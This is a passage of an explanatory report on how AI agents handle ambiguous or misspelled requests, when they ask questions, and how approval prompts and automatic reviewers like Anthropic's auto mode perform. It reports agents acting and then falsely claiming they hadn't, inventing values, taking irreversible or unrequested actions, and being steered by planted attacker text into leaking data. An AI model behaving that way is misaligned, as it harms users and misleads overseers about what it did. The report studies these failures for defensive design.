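In the last row, the agent swapped the two cities. Both are real and came from the user, so a check can detect the error only by comparing each value with the role the user gave it.

Other experiments contain errors of this kind. Iyer wrote 400 calls that used one tool's name with the fields and values of another. The schema check let 61 of them through because the two tools had matching fields, and no schema check could stop these because they have exactly the form of valid calls. In Chethan's test without lists, the model produced a valid identifier in 14 cases, but 3 of those identifiers belonged to a different operation. For example, S4 is the bonding station in the aircraft plant and the tablet press in the pharmaceutical plant.

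The Latent Critic might also miss the swapped cities. Its mask records only whether the user has given a detail, so both cities have a 1 even when the agent swaps them. The automatic labels would therefore train the adapter to treat the swapped booking as correct.

ToolFence has another check that could catch the swap. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the request and ties each sensitive parameter to an exact value or to a specific field in a tool's output. If it ties the destination to Sydney, the swapped call fails. In one test, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 5.1% to 24.0% when Li and colleagues removed this check. Like the policies written for a single request, the check depends on a second model reading the request correctly.

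It also can't help when the request itself contains the wrong value. In another test, ToolFence let through 5 of 285 unauthorized calls, all from one task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. The number did come from the user. A mistyped airport code such as LAN passes for the same reason.

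## Misspelled and ambiguous requests: guess or ask

If the employee types LAN but has a meeting in Los Angeles on the calendar that day, the agent can book Lansing as written, silently change the code to LAX, or ask. If a request leaves out the date, an agent that doesn't ask has to invent one, and if the request fits two dates, it has to pick one. Answering a question takes the employee a few seconds, while a wrong guess may waste a ticket.

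### One plausible correction or several

If a user types "teh", a model can correct it without asking, because the user almost certainly meant "the". Other misspellings have more than one plausible correction. *Jais 3* (2026), the Jais Team's technical report on a family of Arabic-centric language models, gives the example of a user who wants to compare the growth of startups in Riyadh and "Duba". The user may have meant Dubai, but Duba is also a city in Saudi Arabia. A model that silently changes the name to Dubai may answer the wrong question.

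Developers of spelling software tested for this before current agents existed. *NeuSpell* (2020), a toolkit for correcting spelling, comes with a test set of 322 sentences, each with one mistake that only context can resolve. In the startup example, the context suggests Dubai, but not strongly enough to rule out the Saudi city.

The Jais Team wanted its models to answer the intended question when they could work it out, and to ask when they couldn't. To teach this, it had another language model write 10,000 prompts with ambiguous misspellings, in English and Arabic, and two responses to each. It instructed that model to write responses that assumed the most likely meaning when that was safe and asked when a guess could make the answer unhelpful. The team left all 20,000 examples out of the final training set because the final model "no longer showed this weakness". The team gives no figure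 with this explanation, so the claim is hard to assess.

The team did train on 5,131 questions with corrupted wording but recoverable meaning. An earlier Jais model had handled such questions correctly almost every time, except when the mistake produced another real word. In Arabic, changing one letter turns "fasting" into "the hunter". When a question about the physical benefits of fasting contained that mistake, the model described the benefits of hunting. LAN is the same kind of mistake because nothing in the request looks misspelled.

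### What ordinary typos do to a confidence threshold

Random typos do less harm on average. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, measured their effect on models that choose from a list of options and give each option a probability. The models sorted short requests to a virtual assistant by type, such as a question about the weather or a request for music. Brom's program altered 5%, 10% or 20% of the words by replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard, deleting or doubling letters, or swapping two letters. A mixed version also swapped neighbouring words and removed capitals, punctuation and accents.

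The typos and the mixed noise lowered the accuracy of Jev, a commercial model, by 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points. Laya, an open model, lost 4.6 to 9.6 points as released and 2.4 to 5.7 points after extra training on this task.

Even losses that look this small can undo a safeguard that many companies might use. Suppose a company wants at least 95% of its automatic decisions to be right. It takes a sample of requests with known answers and finds a probability above which the model is right often enough. The model then decides alone above that threshold and passes everything else to a person. Brom set thresholds this way on many samples of clean text, with a margin for chance variation in each sample. He then applied them to the mixed noise, with typos in 10% of words. The table gives the results for English.

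| Model | Accuracy, clean text | Accuracy, noisy text | Thresholds that missed 95%, clean text | Thresholds that missed 95%, noisy text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.1% | 94.8% | 0% | 75% |
| Laya, with extra training | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 97% |
| Laya, as released | 81.6% | 74.4% | 1% | 18% |

A small loss of accuracy was enough to make Jev miss the target. Its threshold let it decide more than 99% of the English requests alone, so its accuracy on those was close to its overall accuracy of 96.1%. That was about one point above the target, and the noise lowered it by 1.3 points. The released version of Laya seems to have done better on noisy English text, but 98% of its thresholds missed the target on noisy Portuguese text.

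Brom also searched for the single typo that would do the most damage to each request. That typo changed the specially trained Laya's decision on 27.5% of 200 Portuguese requests. In English, the typo in "open temprature" made the model treat a weather query as a request to play music. The model gave that wrong answer a probability of only 33%, so a threshold would have stopped it, but in two Portuguese examples the wrong answer had a probability of 90% or more. Users don't choose their typos to cause damage, so these figures are a worst case. The decisions that changed had a median probability of 0.9999 before the typo, so a very high probability on clean text doesn't show that the decision will stay the same after a typo.

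A company can reduce the problem by setting its threshold on real messages, including those with typos. Adding noise to Laya's training data also helped, recovering about half of the lost accuracy in Portuguese with no measurable loss on clean text.

Brom's models choose from a list, so the results apply only indirectly to agents. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested tool calls directly, with 21 models and 199 single-request tasks. The tests added typos to the request, reworded it, or reworded the descriptions of the tools and parameters. On average, these changes lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points for every model. Misleading information about the tools lowered accuracy by about 40 points, and simulated tool failures lowered it by about 30. The margin of error for a single model was around 7 points, so the results can't show which models handle typos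 best, and the average doesn't separate typos from rewording.

Each of these tasks also had one correct call, which the typos were not supposed to change. The test therefore covers misspellings like "teh" much better than it covers LAN. Zhou and colleagues do cite a real case in which a user misspelled the name of a tool, the misspelling ended up in the tool call, and the software crashed. A schema check would have caught that call.

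Together, the experiments suggest that agents should correct most typos without comment. A question is worth asking when two corrections would lead to different actions.

### Pairs of tasks, and an agent that always asks

Missing and ambiguous details are harder for agents than typos. They are also harder to test, because an agent that asked about everything would get full marks on a test made up only of unclear requests. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests agents on pairs of tasks that differ in a single change to the request, the tools or the data. The agent should act in one task and hold back in the other, either by asking a question or by refusing. For the flight example, a pair might be the employee's full request and the same request without the date.

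An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right. An agent that always asks fails every task in which it should act, and one that always acts fails all the others, so both score zero. An agent that ignores the content and acts at random with probability *p* passes a pair with probability

*p* × (1 − *p*)

This is highest when *p* is one half, so such an agent can't expect to score above 25%.

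Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs in 42 simulated environments, covering eight reasons for an agent to hold back, and tested 17 models on them. The table shows some of these models, with their overall scores and their scores for the two reasons most relevant here.

| Model | All eight reasons | Missing detail | Ambiguous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 69.4% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
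| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.4% | 57.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 60.5% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.7% | 51.4% | 50.0% |
| GLM-5 | 47.8% | 49.1% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 51.6% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 43.8% | 19.2% |

Across the 17 models, the average score was about 51% for missing details and 39% for ambiguous actions. A missing detail may be easier to notice than a phrase with two meanings, because the agent can compare the request with the fields a tool requires. Each reason has only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model attempted every task once, so small differences between models in the last two columns mean little.

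The two leading models had almost the same overall score but different strengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted correctly in 90.5% of the tasks that called for action but held back in only 65.4% of those that didn't. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76.5% and 79.0%, and was the only model that did better at holding back than at acting. On average, the models scored 80.6% for acting and 59.1% for holding back.

Models that got better at tasks did not always get better at holding back. Newer Claude and Gemini models had improved at holding back, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models had become better at acting but worse at holding back. The models were also no better at holding back when a mistake would change something. They did so correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that involved an action such as sending or deleting, compared with 61.8% of those that only asked for information.

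The failures also differ in how much harm they do. In 17.8% of the tasks where the agent should have held back, it did so without telling the user why. In 19.7% it went ahead, and in another 2.6% it acted and then claimed that it hadn't, or that it was refusing. Sometimes the agent noticed the problem only after an irreversible step. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, when it was too late to keep the original seat.

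Liu and colleagues count a refusal the same as a question. That makes sense for their purpose, but an employee who forgot the date would much rather hear "Which day?" than "I can't book this flight." The scores therefore don't show how often the models asked a useful question.

### How often models ask

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), Gulati, Gupta and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers counted the questions that three models asked when given office tasks with missing information. The models worked on a simulated company network and had a tool for asking a simulated user, who supplied the missing information on request.

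| Model | Sessions with at least one question | Average point of the first question | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | not compared here |

Gulati and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as asking too much. That label is doubtful because all of these tasks were missing something, although the agent could complete some of them anyway. They also suggest that Claude succeeded more often because it asked better questions, but by their own description GPT-5.2's questions were more specific, such as whether to use fiscal or calendar quarter figures. The two models differ in many other ways, and both failed most of the time, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of asking.

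A model may fail to ask because it doesn't notice the problem, or it may notice and answer anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for instance, has a different answer for each film version. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the same questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

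Giving the models relevant passages from Wikipedia made them ask for clarification even less often. This could matter for agents, which often look things up before they act. The passages help a model find an answer, but it can't tell from them which version of *Annie* the user meant.

Su and Cardie suspect that training is responsible, because human raters tend to reward a direct answer, but their experiment doesn't test that explanation. It also used older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered questions without using tools. The experiment does show that a model can recognize ambiguity even if it rarely asks clarifying questions. Prompting the model in a separate step to judge whether the request is clear may reveal ambiguities it would otherwise not mention.

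### Early and late answers

If the agent does ask, whether the answer helps can depend on when it asks. Gulati and colleagues studied this by disabling the agent's tool for asking questions and inserting the missing information at set points in the task. For example, an agent might learn after 30 steps that a report should use fiscal quarters, when it has already built a table for calendar quarters.

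They describe the value of an answer at time *t* with the bound

*V*(*t*) ≤ *V*(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*))

*V*(0) is the value of having the answer at the start, and *C*(*t*) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. If 60% of the actions depended on it, the answer keeps at most 40% of its original value. The formula assumes that none of these actions can be undone, which is too pessimistic for a draft but about right for a nonrefundable ticket.

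The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded, for two sets of tasks. In some cases the agent lacked the goal (what it should produce), and in others it lacked an input (such as which data to use).

| When the information arrived | Tool tasks, goal missing | Tool tasks, input missing | Code repair, goal missing | Code repair, input missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
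| In the original request | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

On the tool tasks, the agent did almost as well when it learned the goal early as when it knew the goal from the start, but most of the benefit was gone if it learned the goal halfway through. The benefit of supplying a missing input declined more gradually, perhaps because the agent could find some of the information by exploring.

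In code repair, even an answer that came after 90% of the work left the agent better off than no answer, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. Programmers can usually revise code, which may explain the difference. Each column covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model. Such small samples can produce uneven results, such as the 100% in the last column, which is higher than the result with complete information. The safest conclusion is that agents should settle the goal within the first few steps, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked their first question much later.

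### Newer models in AM-Bench

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five more recent models (two from the GPT-5.6 series, two versions of DeepSeek V4, and GLM-5.3), each in four host programs. Each of its 48 tasks has a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. For example, the complete version of one task is to report the number of lines in a file. The ambiguous version is to give a suitable summary of the file, and the version with a missing goal names the file but not what the agent should produce.

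Over 20,160 runs, the three kinds of gap had different effects.

| What was unclear or missing | Main effect compared with the complete request |
|---|---|
| The goal | The agent completed the task less often, by 57.2 percentage points |
| The context, such as which source to use | The agent processed about 66,600 more tokens (pieces of text) per run, with no gain in success |
| The constraints | The agent kept to the constraints less often, by 73.0 points, but completed the task almost as often as before |

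An unclear constraint is therefore the easiest problem to overlook, because the agent finishes the work and the result looks right. If the employee forgets to mention that the ticket must be refundable, the agent will still deliver a ticket. Huang and colleagues applied the original constraints in every version, so an agent could fail by breaking a rule that nobody had told it. For that reason, the figure of 73 points shouldn't be read as a measure of carelessness.

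For all three kinds, missing information reduced success more than ambiguous information did. But in AgentAbstain, most models did better on missing details than on ambiguous actions. These results are compatible, since an agent may notice a missing detail more easily than an ambiguity but do worse if it carries on anyway. An ambiguous request at least narrows the possibilities.

Huang and colleagues also estimated how much the agents' questions could have helped. Nobody answered the questions during the runs, so they compared each run that contained one with runs of the same agent on the complete version of the task. The estimated gain is

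gain = (share of runs with a question) × (success with complete information − success in those runs)

Suppose an agent asks the user for clarification in 30% of its runs, and complete information would raise its success rate in those runs from 10% to 70%. Its overall success rate would then rise by 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percentage points. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes the user supplies everything that is missing.

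Even so, the estimated gains were mainly in finished tasks, and most of the constraint violations remained. One likely reason is that an agent has no reason to ask about a rule it doesn't know exists. Questions are therefore unlikely to reveal a company's spending limits or privacy rules, but the company can put those in the static policy, where they apply whether or not anyone mentions them.

How often the agents asked questions also varied more between host programs than between models. The 52% for GPT-5.2 and the 0% for Gemini 3 Flash therefore describe those models in one set-up. A company that wants its agent to ask more or less often may get further by changing the host program than by changing the model.

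### Choosing a question by what the answer would tell

An agent with several doubts must decide which ones to ask about. One method compares how much information each answer would provide. Gulati and colleagues trace this idea to work by the statistician Lindley in 1956 and by Howard in 1966, and list several recent versions for language models.

The method measures the agent's uncertainty as entropy:

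*H* = − Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the probability of each reading, and entropy is measured in bits. Two equally likely readings give an entropy of 1 bit. If one reading has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because the agent is already fairly sure. The information gain of a question is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it.

Suppose that on Monday, November 30, the employee writes, "Book me a flight from Boston to LAN next Friday." "Next Friday" could mean December 4 or December 11, and the agent considers both equally likely. If it asks which date the employee means, the answer reduces the entropy from 1 bit to zero, a gain of 1 bit. Asking whether the employee prefers a window seat might be useful for another reason, but the gain is zero because both dates remain equally likely.

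The agent is also unsure about the destination. Based on the calendar, it assigns a 90% probability that the employee really means Lansing and 10% that they mean Los Angeles. Asking about the city would yield 0.47 bits of information, which is less than asking about the date would yield.

That ranking leaves out the cost of a mistake. Suppose moving the flight to the other Friday costs $40, while a ticket to the wrong city wastes the full $310.

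| Question | Information gain | Chance that the best guess is wrong | Cost of a wrong guess | Expected loss that the answer avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 4 or 11? | 1 bit | 50% | $40 | $20 |
| Lansing or Los Angeles? | 0.47 bits | 10% | $310 | $31 |
| Window or aisle? | 0 bits about the date or city | – | – | $0 from those two doubts |

Once the costs count, the question about the city comes first. A simple rule follows from this. If *p* is the probability of the best guess, *L* the loss if it is wrong, and *c* the cost of asking, the agent should ask when

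(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

If a question costs $2 of the employee's time, both doubts are worth raising, and the agent can ask about them in one message. Since a wrong guess about the city could lose $310, the agent should guess only if it is more than about 99.4% sure. If the mistake would only be in a draft that took $4 of someone's time to correct, the agent could guess whenever its best guess was more likely right than wrong.

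The difficult part is estimating *p*. Samsung researchers working on the Latent Critic found that a model often gives a high probability to values it has invented, and Brom's thresholds failed once ordinary typos appeared. Such probabilities are too imprecise to support a threshold of 99.4%. For common requests, a company might instead estimate *p* from its own records, for example by counting how often employees who entered LAN later changed the booking to Los Angeles.

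### What needless questions cost

An agent could avoid most wrong guesses by asking about everything, but each unnecessary question would be a false stop, and people would soon stop using the agent or stop reading its questions carefully.

In Brom's data, the benefit of human review falls quickly as more requests are reviewed. On 1,000 clean Portuguese requests, Jev made 53 errors when it decided everything alone. Passing the least certain 10% to a person removed 32 of those errors, or one for about every three reviews. Passing the next 10% removed one error for about every six reviews, and after that almost no errors were left. The specially trained Laya made fewer errors to begin with, so the number of reviews needed to remove one error rose faster, from about 5 to about 25. The same pattern probably applies to asking the user questions, where the first few prevent many mistakes and later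 ones mostly interrupt the user.

Asking a model to look for ambiguity first would not solve this by itself. Su and Cardie found that most of their models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests, of which 100 are ambiguous. If the model flags 70% of the ambiguous requests and half of the clear ones, the agent will ask 70 useful questions and 450 needless ones, or more than six needless questions for every useful one.

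The agent can cut that number by asking only when the possible readings of a request lead to different actions and a mistake would be hard to undo. Because the models in AgentAbstain were no more careful with actions than with reports, a company can't rely on the model to make that distinction. The host can enforce it instead, for example by requiring the user to state or confirm the date for every purchase while letting the agent search freely.

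For the employee's request, the agent could look up fares to both cities on both Fridays without asking, since a search commits nobody to a flight. Before buying, it would ask once, "Lansing or Los Angeles, and December 4 or 11?" With an approval prompt, the employee would only consent to details already filled in. A busy employee can approve a ticket to LAN without reading it, but has to choose a city to answer the agent's question.

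## What people approve when an agent asks permission

An approval prompt protects users only if they read it and refuse when something is wrong. People who see dozens of prompts a day tend to stop reading them closely. Designers call this approval fatigue. In August 2026, Yan tested three ways of asking for permission with people outside the software industry, whom personal agents now reach.

### Three ways to supervise the same day

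Yan recruited US residents through the testing service UserTesting, paid them $10 each, and kept 113 of the 121 complete submissions. Every participant supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions, from sorting the inbox in the morning to handling travel plans in the evening. The user's tasks required 11 of these actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. The descriptions of the actions were in plain language and included the data, recipient or amount involved.

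Each participant used one of three designs:

- Approve everything (34 people). The assistant asked before each of the 18 actions.
- Model review (44 people). A language model passed the actions that it judged to fit the request and referred the rest to the participant. Yan ran the model once beforehand, so everyone in this group got the same 10 prompts.
- Standing rules (35 people). Before the day began, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five actions outside these categories, such as searching the inbox, ran automatically.

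| | Approve everything | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% (97 of 245) |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent per person | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s, including setting the rules |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving everything and 14.5 points less than model review. Only the first difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The time saved compared with approving everything was within the margin of error, but Yan expects savings to grow with longer use because people set the rules only once.

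Yan also measured the share of required actions that went through, which was 94.1% when people approved everything and 96.9% with model review. It also stayed high with standing rules, and "never" rules blocked 11 of the 385 required actions.

### Why the standing rules did worst

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Almost half of the participants chose "ask" for all four categories. As a result, most of the decisions that the rules could have settled in advance became prompts during the day.

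Each of the 35 participants faced seven overreach actions, or 245 in total. The "never" rules blocked 31 of them and the "allow" rules let 15 run. The remaining 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of those. The share of overreach that ran was therefore

15/245 + (199/245) × (133/199) ≈ 0.06 + 0.81 × 0.67 ≈ 60%

The same rules would have blocked about 61% of overreach if people had approved only 40.3% of these prompts, which was the approval rate among those who decided on everything one by one. So the weak result came from the approvals, not from the few "allow" rules.

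Part of the high approval rate may be due to who saw the prompts. People who had set "never" for private data didn't get a prompt about reading messages, so those who got one were probably more willing to agree. But this can't explain the whole difference, because even if everyone with a "never" or "allow" rule had seen the prompts and refused them all, the approval rate would still have been 54.3%, well above the rate for the other two designs.

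| Overreach action | Approve everything | Model review | Standing rules, when set to "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
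| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The experiment doesn't show why people with standing rules approved more. Perhaps setting rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the dangerous cases. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, even though the protection differed. Their earlier preferences didn't reliably predict what they approved. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" to a similar example before the day began and then got a prompt about the action itself. They approved it in 24 of those cases.

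Choosing "ask" was reasonable. A "never" rule on spending would have blocked the ride to the airport, and "allow" would have let the agent buy the lounge pass. Private information was the only category where "never" would have stopped all the overreach without blocking anything people wanted, and they could not have known that when they chose. Yan suggests developing narrower rules from how people use the system. For example, if a user keeps approving messages to one person, the system could offer to allow messages to that person and keep asking about others. That rule would be much narrower than the "Allow Always" setting that covered all of Robb's Marketplace buyers.

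### Correct referrals, wrong decisions

The model reviewer referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, along with three required ones: the airport ride, moving a promotional email to the trash, and deleting a duplicate itinerary. Participants approved 142 of the 308 overreach prompts, or 46.1%. Although the reviewer caught all the overreach, this design stopped little more than half of it, because participants made the final decision with no better information than before. The prompts had the same neutral wording in all three designs and didn't explain what was doubtful about an action.

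Blocking every action the model referred to a person would have stopped all the overreach, but also 3 of the 11 required actions, including the ride. So referring doubtful actions to a person makes sense, provided the person gets some help judging them. For instance, a prompt could show that the request didn't mention private messages.

Not every approval was a mistake. A traveller who hadn't thought of insurance may be glad of the offer, and an explicit yes to a clear question is a form of permission. Most people evidently saw no harm in a phone call to the airport. Without the call, the approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, but the pattern remains. Permanently deleting a work record is harder to see as a welcome suggestion, yet under each design more than a third of the people who got that prompt agreed to it.

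### How much weight the experiment can bear

The study was a simulation, so participants had no real money, messages or records at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes. Approval fatigue over weeks of use could make the results worse, while real consequences could make people more careful. Yan alone wrote the actions, decided which counted as overreach and analysed the results. Participants gave informed consent, but the study had no formal ethics review because Yan had no access to a review board.

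Recruitment is another weakness. Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people only for the standing-rules group because it was smaller. The late recruits didn't create the result, because the gap between standing rules and approving everything was already 25.0 points in the first sample, which had only 16 people with standing rules.

Yan also checked by hand which category each action belonged to. A live system would have to work this out from the tools' descriptions. In a separate test, a language model categorized 120 tools this way, and simulated "never" rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped.

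### Approvals in real use

Evidence from actual use comes mainly from Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code normally asked before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

These rates alone don't prove carelessness, because an attentive user would also approve 97 of 100 commands if 97 were harmless. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they do object when they read something closely. But a plan usually contains more choices to disagree with than a single command does, which could also explain the difference.

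An experiment with 1,053 paid testers measured this more directly. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

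The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to worry than a developer would. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing the prompts, so it also had an interest in the outcome. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had just as little at stake at the start. Approval fatigue would produce such a decline, although people with long sessions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

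Many users also avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% had at some point switched off the checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A company that adds prompts to make its agent safer may therefore end up with fewer real checks if its staff respond by giving the agent broad standing permissions.

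### A model in place of the prompt

Anthropic's answer is auto mode, in which a second model reviews most of the risky tool calls. This reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and the reviewer doesn't see text planted in a web page. It first checks the calls quickly, then reasons more slowly about any that look suspicious.

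Anthropic measured both kinds of error. On 10,000 tool calls by its own staff, the first pass alone stopped 8.5% of harmless calls, and the two passes together stopped 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far while trying to help, the first pass alone let 6.6% through, and the full system let 17% through. Since 17% of 52 is only about nine actions, the true rate could be quite different.

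In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Yan's participants, by contrast, could give consent themselves, but they often didn't object to things they had never asked for.

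In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they stopped. If 10 of 1,000 commands were dangerous, people as inattentive as the testers would be interrupted 1,000 times and catch one or two of the dangerous ones. If the error rates from the two tests carried over, auto mode would catch about nine and wrongly stop about four of the 990 harmless commands.

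Auto mode also differs from Yan's model review by blocking doubtful calls and telling the agent why. The agent can then look for a safer way or ask the user directly. The system returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A person therefore makes fewer of the decisions that Yan's participants handled badly, but a wrongly blocked action may delay the agent.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who used each mode and for what work.

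Ambiguous requests are harder for the reviewer. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it let through most of the actions that exceeded the user's authorization. They don't consider this result comparable with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that the reviewer may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous. So even with a better reviewer, the agent still needs to ask what the user meant.

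The reviewer does look at some parameters. In one example from Anthropic, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic says auto mode blocks this call because the user may have meant another job. But since the reviewer isn't given the tools' results, it can't distinguish a job number that the agent looked up from one it made up. Labels showing where each value came from, like those in ToolFence, could supply that information without exposing the reviewer to the full text of the results.

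Auto mode's rules also concern dangerous actions, such as deletions and data leaks. Booking a flight for the wrong day is an ordinary purchase with one wrong value, so the 89% figure is a poor guide to how many such errors auto mode would catch. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to critical systems themselves.

Even so, automatic review is becoming the norm. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions have started in auto mode on every plan since version 2.1.283. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its Claude apps on three plans.

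### Whether people notice a wrong date or payee

All seven of Yan's overreach actions were things the user hadn't asked for, rather than requested actions with one wrong detail, such as the right flight on the wrong day. No published study appears to have measured how often people notice that kind of honest mistake in an approval prompt. The closest evidence comes from prompts with planted errors and from people checking an agent's finished work.

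In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 actions each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only invoice totals. Text planted by an attacker leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so a permission request that describes only this last step looks harmless.

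Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact parameters as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

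More information helped, but people took about twice as long to decide. The last version showed a quote of the user's original restriction together with the effect of the action, for instance that the attachment contained raw invoice rows. It did better than the log, but the difference in unsafe approvals was within the margin of error.

In 40 of the 120 unsafe decisions with each prompt, the problem was visible in the call itself, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient. These cases are the closest match to a wrong payee. Volunteers approved 10 of the 40 with the log and 7 of the 40 with the last version, even though the prompt contained both the instruction and the parameter that broke it. They had also seen that bad requests were common, so people will probably miss more errors where errors are rare. The volunteers were unpaid and the analysis was exploratory, so the figures are rough.

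In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed a web-browsing agent inventing values while 12 employees of a technology company used it for ordinary tasks. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six participants' attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of the six noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Another participant ordered pizza with two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

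Programmers had similar trouble with an agent's code. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found that 36 participants often missed hidden defects while feeling confident, but readily noticed a fault when it made a check fail visibly. A wrong date is usually a hidden defect, because the booking goes through and nothing looks wrong until the traveller checks the ticket.

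Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then looked for a better way to present an agent's work. Participants recognised 65% of wrong answers when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and 39% when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps. A flowchart could make a wrong answer more convincing because the steps looked reasonable. The comparison involved only 12 people, and the tasks differed between displays. In a further test with 12 people, an interface based on the list helped participants find errors faster but didn't make their final judgements meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than people using the original display.

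For a flight booking, the list of assumptions suggests a prompt that separates what the employee wrote from what the agent chose:

```
You wrote:         Boston to LAX, next Friday
This will buy:     Boston to Los Angeles, Friday, December 4, $310
The agent chose:   December 4, not December 11
```

The last line points the employee to the one value they never gave. Nobody has tested whether such a line would reduce wrong approvals. A participant in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of how often agents should ask for confirmation, objected to the idea of checking every step: "I'd rather do it myself." Like clarifying questions, the prompt is better kept for actions that are hard to undo. The prompt protects the employee only if the system buys exactly what it displayed, so Hossain and colleagues' design checks the call again if any parameter changes after approval.

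## Tying a payment to the booking the customer approved

After a customer approves a flight, the agent may still send the wrong date, or the fare may change before the payment goes through. In November 2026, four companies reported a live flight booking in which the payment system could compare the charge with what the customer had approved. They were Booked AI, a startup with an AI travel agent; Travelport, which connects travel sellers with airlines; Basis Theory, which stores card details; and Mastercard.

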